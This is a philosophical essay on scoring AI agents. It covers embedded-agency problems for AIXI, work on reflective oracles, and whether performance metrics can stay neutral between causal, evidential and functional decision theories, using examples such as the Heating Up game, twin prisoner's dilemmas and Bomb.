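Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as the reference machine, so the scorer does not have to choose one. They prove that an agent's size limits its interactivity, and that an agent seeking an approximate version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Interactivity measures how well an agent keeps adapting, regardless of payoffs. This is useful to someone who has not yet decided what the agent is for, but a designer with a definite goal cannot use it to determine which program will achieve that goal.

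### The Heating Up game

Soares gives a small example of why an agent's computing should affect its score. An agent may take one prize from a box of ten. It could get all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires a very large calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

| What the agent does | Stays cool | Overheats |
|---|---|---|
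| Takes one prize | 1 | 0 |
| Cracks the box | 10 | 0 |

Two programs can choose the same prize but get different results. One chooses it immediately and gets it. The other first attempts the calculation, overheats and gives up, so it gets nothing. If an agent has a probability p of completing the calculation without overheating, and otherwise gets nothing, trying is worth 10p on average. It should try only if p is above 0.1, and p depends on its hardware as well as its code.

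Soares points out that the Legg–Hutter measure cannot include this game, because the measure's environments receive only the agent's actions. In an online discussion of his report, one reader suggested giving the agent heat sensors so that it could learn which of its actions tend to come before a rise in temperature, as people do. The reply was that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might succeed if the game had a heat channel, but the score gives no reason to expect it. A version of AIXI with fixed limits on program length and computing time would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps.

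In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) does not think the game is a very good example. If a program that approximates AIXI can control which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn which ones cause heat. If it cannot control them, the game punishes it for something outside its control. Wyeth suggests a version in which overheating makes the hardware carry out the wrong action.

A simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it malfunction. Suppose the robot scores 10 for cleaning such a room but has a 30% chance of malfunctioning and scoring −50 instead. Its expected score for entering is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so it should stay out. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so according to Wyeth it would keep entering, each time expecting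 to act as planned.

### Three open questions

The three choices that Soares lists for scoring any agent become open questions when the universe runs the algorithm. The first is which universes to include. Most possible universes do not contain a given algorithm, so scoring it against all of them makes little sense. But nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a universe to "embed" an algorithm. The set of universes should also include the real world, even if current physics turns out to be wrong.

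If each algorithm is scored only in the environments where it can run, different algorithms will be averaged over different sets of environments. Suppose algorithm A, from the earlier table, is so large that it can run only in environments 1 and 2, while C can run in all five. A then averages 65, compared with 38 for C. If A scores zero in the other three environments, its average falls to 26 and C wins. The choice between these treatments is part of the scoring rule, and a designer who does not know which machine will be available has good reason to count the zeros.

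The second question is how to score success within a universe. An agent might build new sensors, or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether a test of prediction should reward either. The boundary between the agent and the rest of the universe may also move. In the Heating Up game, we need to know what the agent could have done, but if the agent and its universe are both deterministic, only one course of events is possible. Supposing that the agent acted differently means supposing events that violate the universe's rules, and there is no accepted way to do that.

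The third question is how to weight the universes. Soares wants simpler ones to count for more, but it may be hard to define simplicity for a set of possible realities. Limiting their size does not help an agent that must predict the universe it is in. A predictor that considers only universes needing at most t computing steps per turn takes more than t steps per turn to check them all. The universe that runs it therefore also needs more than t steps, so the predictor gives its own universe a probability of zero.

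In the online discussion, the reader also proposed a replacement for the Legg–Hutter formula. It keeps the weights on simple environments but lets the scorer choose a value system V, which assigns a reward to each step based on the observations and actions so far:

score(X) = Σ 2^(−K(E)) · R(X, E, V)

K(E) is the complexity of environment E, as in the original formula, and R is the total reward that V assigns to X in E. The reader argued that if an agent scores well by tampering with its own cameras, the fault is in V, not the agent.

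The reply accepted that an agent has only its observations and prior beliefs to go on, but objected that the formula leaves the difficult part to V. To reward making diamond, for example, computing V would require inferring how much diamond really exists, and a program that could do this would already be most of a general intelligence. The formula is still an improvement for goals whose success can be determined from observations, such as winning a game of chess. It does not address the Heating Up game, because V depends on the agent's observations and actions but not on the computation behind them.

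### What researchers have proved about AIXI

Critics often say that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, usually without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested a natural way to embed it. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world it predicts. Their variant, *joint AIXI*, uses a universal prior to predict its actions and observations as one sequence.

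They consider a simple environment in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards falls towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive level.

The proof relies on actions that exploit the predictor's forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter allow such actions because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so nothing guarantees that it can learn to predict them. But they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose these actions. They have therefore proved that prediction can fail in the worst case, but not that joint AIXI would earn little reward when it chooses its own actions.

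Rescaling the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to one removes this failure. They can add up to less than one because some of the programs the predictor considers never produce another bit. If it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.0001, dividing both by their total raises the first to about 0.9998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps responding. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

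### Agents that can predict themselves

Later work has mostly tried to enable agents to predict their own behaviour. The obvious obstacle is a program that queries a prediction of its own output and then does the opposite. A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. If such a program queries whether it will output 1 more than half the time, the oracle returns "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

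*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to solve the old game theory problem of finding beliefs for several players such that each player gives some probability to the others' best strategies. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a universal predictor with access to such an oracle learns the copying rule that joint AIXI's predictor can miss. It can also learn rules that involve chance, even if the rest of the sequence follows no predictable rule.

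Kusum also bounds how often this predictor can go wrong. If the rule's description and a fixed overhead total 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470. This bound does not solve Wyeth and Hutter's open problem, which concerns predictors without an oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* partly answers the question of which universes to include. It requires that placing any policy under consideration in any environment under consideration produces a universe that the agent also considers. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition because its own behaviour is too hard to compute. The agents in the new theory do meet it, but the theory leaves out agents that rewrite their own code and environments that rewrite the agent.

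An agent can also get a lower payoff because it predicts its own actions. Wyeth describes an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It can easily swim there, but it could also choose to sink after jumping in. Suppose arriving is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. The best policy is to jump and swim. But an agent that treats its own future actions as uncertain will jump only if it thinks it is more than about 91% likely to swim. If its estimate is lower, it stays put and never learns whether it would have swum.

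An agent that simply planned its later actions would jump, but it would also walk into the radioactive room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself does nearly as well as possible, but has since reported that the proof is broken. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limits on computing, since an agent with unlimited computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

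## Whether any score is neutral between decision theories

Decision theories disagree about how to work out what would happen if an agent chose differently, so filling in a payoff table may already favor one of them. Caspar Oesterheld raises this problem in his post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, where he argues that no objective measure of performance can show that one decision theory beats another.

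### What the theories mean by expected value

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. Each spends 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

CDT holds the clone's choice fixed, because Twinky cannot affect it. EDT uses the fact that a clone will almost certainly choose as she does. Their expected sentences, in years, are:

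| Account of expected value | Stay silent | Confess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, if the clone is equally likely to do either | 5.5 | 2.5 | Confess |
| Evidential, if the clone is certain to match | 1 | 5 | Stay silent |

Changing the clone's probability of silence changes the causal figures but not the causal choice, since confessing always saves between 1 and 5 years. The two accounts agree about the sentences and about how similar the clones are. The sceptical argument generalises from cases like this:

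1. Each decision theory is an account of what an option's expected value is.
2. To score the choices that algorithms make, one must use some account of expected value.
3. So where two theories choose differently, a score built from one theory's account favours that theory.

The first premise is compatible with CDT and EDT both telling agents to maximise expected utility, because that instruction leaves open how to calculate it. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the traditional calculation requires the states of the world to be independent of the acts. "The clone stays silent" is causally independent of what Twinky does, but her choice is strong evidence about it. FDT calculates expected utility in a third way, based on the output of the agent's decision function.

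Counting the years that prisoners actually serve does not avoid the second premise. Among a thousand pairs of clones, those who stay silent will average about 1 year and those who confess about 5. A causal decision theorist can accept these figures and still say that each silent prisoner would have gone free if she alone had confessed, because records of actual outcomes do not establish what would have happened otherwise. Supporters of FDT rely on the same point when they recommend smoking in the Smoking Lesion. Greene's experiments go beyond such records, but someone still has to decide whether to vary the act or the theory.

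When the options are algorithms, a causal score can rank a CDT program below a rival. Suppose a designer can choose one program for both Twinky and her clone. Even on the causal account, a program that stays silent is better, because installing it causes both of them to serve 1 year instead of 5. The earlier argument shows that a scorer needs some account of expected value, and that people who reject that account can reject the score. It does not show that every account ranks its own theory first, or that different accounts never agree on a ranking.

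### What counts as the agent

Another argument is that FDT cannot be compared directly with CDT or EDT. On this view, three choices go into a decision theory: whether to evaluate options by their effects or by what they indicate, whether to use the agent's prior or its current beliefs, and whether the agent is a particular physical thing or an algorithm that may run in several places. These choices give eight possible theories. Ordinary CDT and FDT both evaluate options by their effects, but CDT uses current beliefs and a physical agent, while FDT uses a prior and an algorithmic agent.

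On this view, FDT treats Twinky and her clone as one agent in two rooms, while CDT treats them as two agents. A decision problem includes a description of its agents, so the two theories are solving different problems. Comparing them would be like comparing two versions of hedonistic utilitarianism that differ only about which beings are conscious. The two versions would recommend different acts in many dilemmas, but we would learn nothing from that about the ethical principle they share.

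The argument also applies to FDT's supposed advantage over EDT in the Smoking Lesion. If EDT also treats the agent as an algorithm, it can recommend smoking. An agent that smokes because its algorithm recommends it differs from the people among whom smoking is correlated with the lesion, so its choice is not evidence that it has the lesion. The two theories then agree, so their disagreement came from different views of the agent.

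The argument includes an invented theory, *genetic decision theory*, as a counterexample to the claim that good results are a reason to adopt FDT's view of the agent. In this theory an agent is its genetic material, so identical twins count as a single agent. A twin who follows the theory therefore assumes that her sister will choose as she does, and stays silent. Two twins who follow it serve 1 year each, while two who follow CDT serve 5 years each. Genetic decision theory "outperforms" CDT, but nobody would take this as a reason to identify people with their genes.

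An obvious reply is that the genetic view makes false predictions. People who grew up with an identical twin know that their twin sometimes chooses differently. If the twin follows CDT and confesses, the genetic theorist expects 1 year in prison and gets 10. The defender of the argument accepts this and thinks it supports the argument, because the genetic view's inaccuracy is what counts against it, and we could have tested that without comparing prison sentences.

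Accuracy is not a basis for choosing between CDT and FDT. A CDT agent can know that it has an exact copy and correctly predict that the copy will act as it does, but it gives no weight to results it does not cause.

Another reply is to put followers of all the theories into a simulated world and see who ends up best off, as Robert Axelrod did with strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But somebody has to decide how often each problem occurs. Suppose a share s of an agent's opponents are twins running the same program as the agent, and the rest are twins who always confess. The average sentences are then:

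| Theory | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.6 | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic decision theory | 5.5 years | 4.6 years | 10 − 9s |
| CDT | 5 years | 5 years | 5 |

Genetic decision theory wins when s is above 5/9 (about 0.56), so suitable weights can put even a theory that nobody holds ahead of CDT. The simulation also scores whole programs and lets an opponent's program change with the agent's. Someone who wants to score single acts would not accept this setup.

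The claim that the theories cannot be compared at all seems too strong. A designer who cares how long one particular prisoner spends in jail can compare the programs by counting those years, whatever each theory regards as the agent. That comparison does not show which view of the agent is correct, or whether the prisoner's choice was rational.

### Whether "winning" is enough

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, extend the sceptical case to beliefs. They often hear the advice to choose principles of rationality by seeing which ones "win", and they argue that it either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or replaces a person's real goals with some other measure.

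Winning can mean avoiding dominated strategies. Wald's complete class results and similar arguments for Bayesianism show that people who avoid such strategies choose as if they had some prior. These arguments don't show which prior to have, or that anyone must consciously use one. The prior that fits someone's choices afterwards may have nothing to do with what that person believes.

Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a rule that takes a range of probabilities, works out which plans are permissible, and lets the agent pick any of them. The agent can pick by maximin, minimax regret or a moral rule and still avoid sure losses. With a range of weights like the one considered earlier for algorithms A, B and C, we could not choose among them just by avoiding dominated strategies.

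Some philosophers doubt even that a person must avoid a sure loss over a series of choices made at different times. On Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view, a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers. The later one need not spare the earlier one a sure loss, although the earlier one may have good reason to limit the later one's options.

Winning could instead mean doing well in the long run. A learning method may eventually match the best available strategy if it can try the options often enough and see the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that they care about results they can't observe repeatedly, such as whether a change to an advanced AI system leads to catastrophe. They see only proxies for these results, and need further assumptions to connect the two. Long-run guarantees also fail if the agent can get stuck in a trap.

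A method's past success is a reason to trust it only if it will work next time for similar reasons. For example, gut feeling may work well for judging people but badly for picking shares, which makes sense because we would expect human intuition to track other people's characters better than share prices. Past success cannot support all our beliefs about what makes methods work, because we would then need a reason to trust the methods that produced those beliefs. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that at some point we have to rely on principles such as Occam's razor, which we accept for reasons other than their measured performance.

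A commenter on their post replies that we accept even those principles because they have worked, and would drop them if they led to wrong conclusions. This describes how people revise their methods, but to conclude from it that a method will keep working in new conditions, we would again have to assume that the future resembles the past.

People sometimes also say that a theory wins because it recommends what they already consider sensible. Someone may, for example, reject EDT because it recommends paying in a blackmail problem where refusing seems the winning choice. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that if we judge acts by their consequences, whether a rule recommends a particular act cannot itself be a test of the rule. They do not object to using intuitions about which acts lead to good results.

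Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument does not make all standards equally good. People can still examine their principles and decide which are most convincing, as they do in ethics. Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement when the principles they accept don't settle a question. Someone who finds precise probabilities more convincing could accept most of their argument and still rank algorithms by expected utility.

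### Choosing an act and choosing a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory should be judged by its outcomes. They write that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she would get more of what she wants, and they ask whether the correct theory could be one that parents should hide from their children. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because instrumental rationality is supposed to help people achieve their goals. The LessWrong post *Why one-box?* points out that two-boxers also accept that rationality is about winning, and that winning means ending up with the most utility.

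Defenders of EDT use a related argument, "Why ain'cha rich?", against CDT. Weatherson replies that EDT foreseeably does worse than some versions of CDT in other cases, so if being foreseeably poorer refutes a theory, it would refute EDT too.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's test conflates a *criterion of rightness*, which defines what makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises out of habit than by calculating the consequences of each one.

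CDT can be read as a criterion, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected effects, or as a procedure, on which an agent estimates those effects before every choice. Someone who accepts the criterion can consistently build a machine that uses a different procedure, since building the machine is itself an act to be judged by its expected effects. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure works best over a lifetime, whereas philosophers usually offer CDT and EDT as criteria.

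He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, a parent would want a child to follow any other theory. In practice, nobody could do the calculations for CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would be mostly simple rules.

The daughter example also raises Oesterheld's problem again. MacAskill says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she adopts EDT. Her adopting it would not remove the gene, so he is hoping for good news, which is EDT's standard. A parent deciding what to teach her would want to know what the teaching would cause. These two standards can favor different theories, so "which theory would be best for a child" has more than one meaning.

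MacAskill proposes *Global CDT*, which applies the same standard to acts, character, rules and everything else. The right option is the one with the best expected effects. It can therefore be right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma and also right to become a person who cooperates, if other people can recognise cooperators and treat them better.

Many supporters of FDT would not accept this division. They offer FDT as a criterion too, and think an agent that follows FDT's recommendations has chosen rightly even if it reached them by some other method. MacAskill argues against this with a problem called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one.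 She would have put no bomb there if she had expected the agent to take the left box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note explaining all this.

FDT recommends taking the left box. If burning to death is as bad as losing L dollars, agents disposed to take the left box lose an average of L/10²⁴ dollars, because they almost never find a bomb in it. Agents disposed to take the right box always lose $100. Before the agent reads the note, being disposed to take the left box is therefore better unless L is more than 10²⁶. But once the agent has read the note, taking the left box costs L dollars and taking the right box costs $100. MacAskill thinks that an agent certain of the outcome of each option should take the better one, and that any plausible theory must respect this.

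Abram Demski replies in the comments that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should score agents on how they handle that whole process. In Bomb, an agent that would take the left box almost never meets the bomb. MacAskill had objected that scoring by the prior would make someone choose an avocado sandwich even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that the policy with the highest prior score is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. The two standards disagree about Bomb, though they agree about the sandwiches, and neither side has miscalculated.

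### Schwarz's objection to FDT

In his published objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be blackmailed again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom threatened. Schwarz replies that this person has already been threatened and can no longer avoid that, so he considers it insane not to pay.

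*Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives an extreme example of crediting a theory for recommending an option that nobody has. Its "Floating Decision Theory" matches CDT except for the rule that anyone who falls off the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this doesn't count in the theory's favour. Defenders of FDT would reject the comparison, because an agent really can refuse to pay.

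Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from neutral premises, and that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it more appropriate to test each theory on the same wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they arose. CDT generally does better on that test, because agents that have already received a threat are better off paying. He acknowledges he can't prove his test is the better one.

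Schwarz also considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. This engineer should count the threats that an agent's dispositions prevent, but FDT may still not be the best choice. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, CDT would recommend silence, because their combined sentence is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise, so silence is never worse than confessing and is sometimes better. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride would refuse blackmail. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

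An FDT agent also considers more than the effects of its own dispositions. In Schwarz's *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father used FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

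That verdict depends on whom the score covers. Suppose a miserable life is worth 1, a good life 10 and not existing 0. Everyone in one family follows FDT, and everyone in another follows CDT. After 20 generations with one child each, the FDT family has had 20 miserable lives, worth 20 in total. The CDT family ended after one good life, worth 10. CDT wins on the average per life, 10 to 1, and FDT wins on the total, 20 to 10.

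Schwarz also objects to restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. If "depends" means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means causal dependence, CDT's defenders can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box. FDT does best in many fair problems on another reading, but Schwarz thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

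### Disagreements about acts and procedures

Distinguishing criteria from procedures removes part of the dispute, because before the predictor acts, CDT, EDT and FDT all favour building a machine that takes one box. Schwarz notes that an agent that has truly bound itself in advance makes no further decision and just carries out the plan.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to use this common ground by treating the strange recommendations as commitments and leaving the theory of rational choice unchanged. A commenter objects that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better account of rationality. Schmied, who wrote the proposal, agrees in *Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026) that it doesn't capture everything in these theories. Schmied thinks the full version of them needs metaphysical claims, and defends those claims.

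Scoring procedures instead of acts also leaves some disagreements between decision theories, but moves them to the earlier choice of which procedure to build. Suppose an agent makes a copy of itself on Monday, chooses a new decision procedure on Tuesday, and plays a prisoner's dilemma against Monday's copy on Wednesday. Because the copy started out identical, it has probably reasoned in the same way. On the causal account, Tuesday's choice can't affect the existing copy, so the new procedure should defect against it but cooperate with any copies made later. On the evidential and functional accounts, the new procedure should cooperate with Monday's copy as well as later ones.

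DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), doubts that competition would settle the matter by making agents of one kind richer, although he is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He discusses Soares's example of a market that will offer one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other they swap places. If both will accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain about $500,000. But once the trade is known, the person who would lose $1 has a reason to refuse. Soares expects agents that follow FDT or a similar theory to accept even then. DiGiovanni replies that CDT agents could commit beforehand to accepting, and that without a commitment we would need a separate reason to think that Alice's and Bob's decisions are linked.

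A commenter asks whether CDT agents that make such commitments have in effect adopted the rival theory. DiGiovanni answers that the two still differ when a commitment comes too late to influence anyone. In a counterfactual mugging that an agent could not have prepared for, an agent that pays loses $100 and gains nothing, so he expects selection to work against agents that pay. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, one family of reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Which agents do well therefore depends on how they learn and on whether others can see their commitments.
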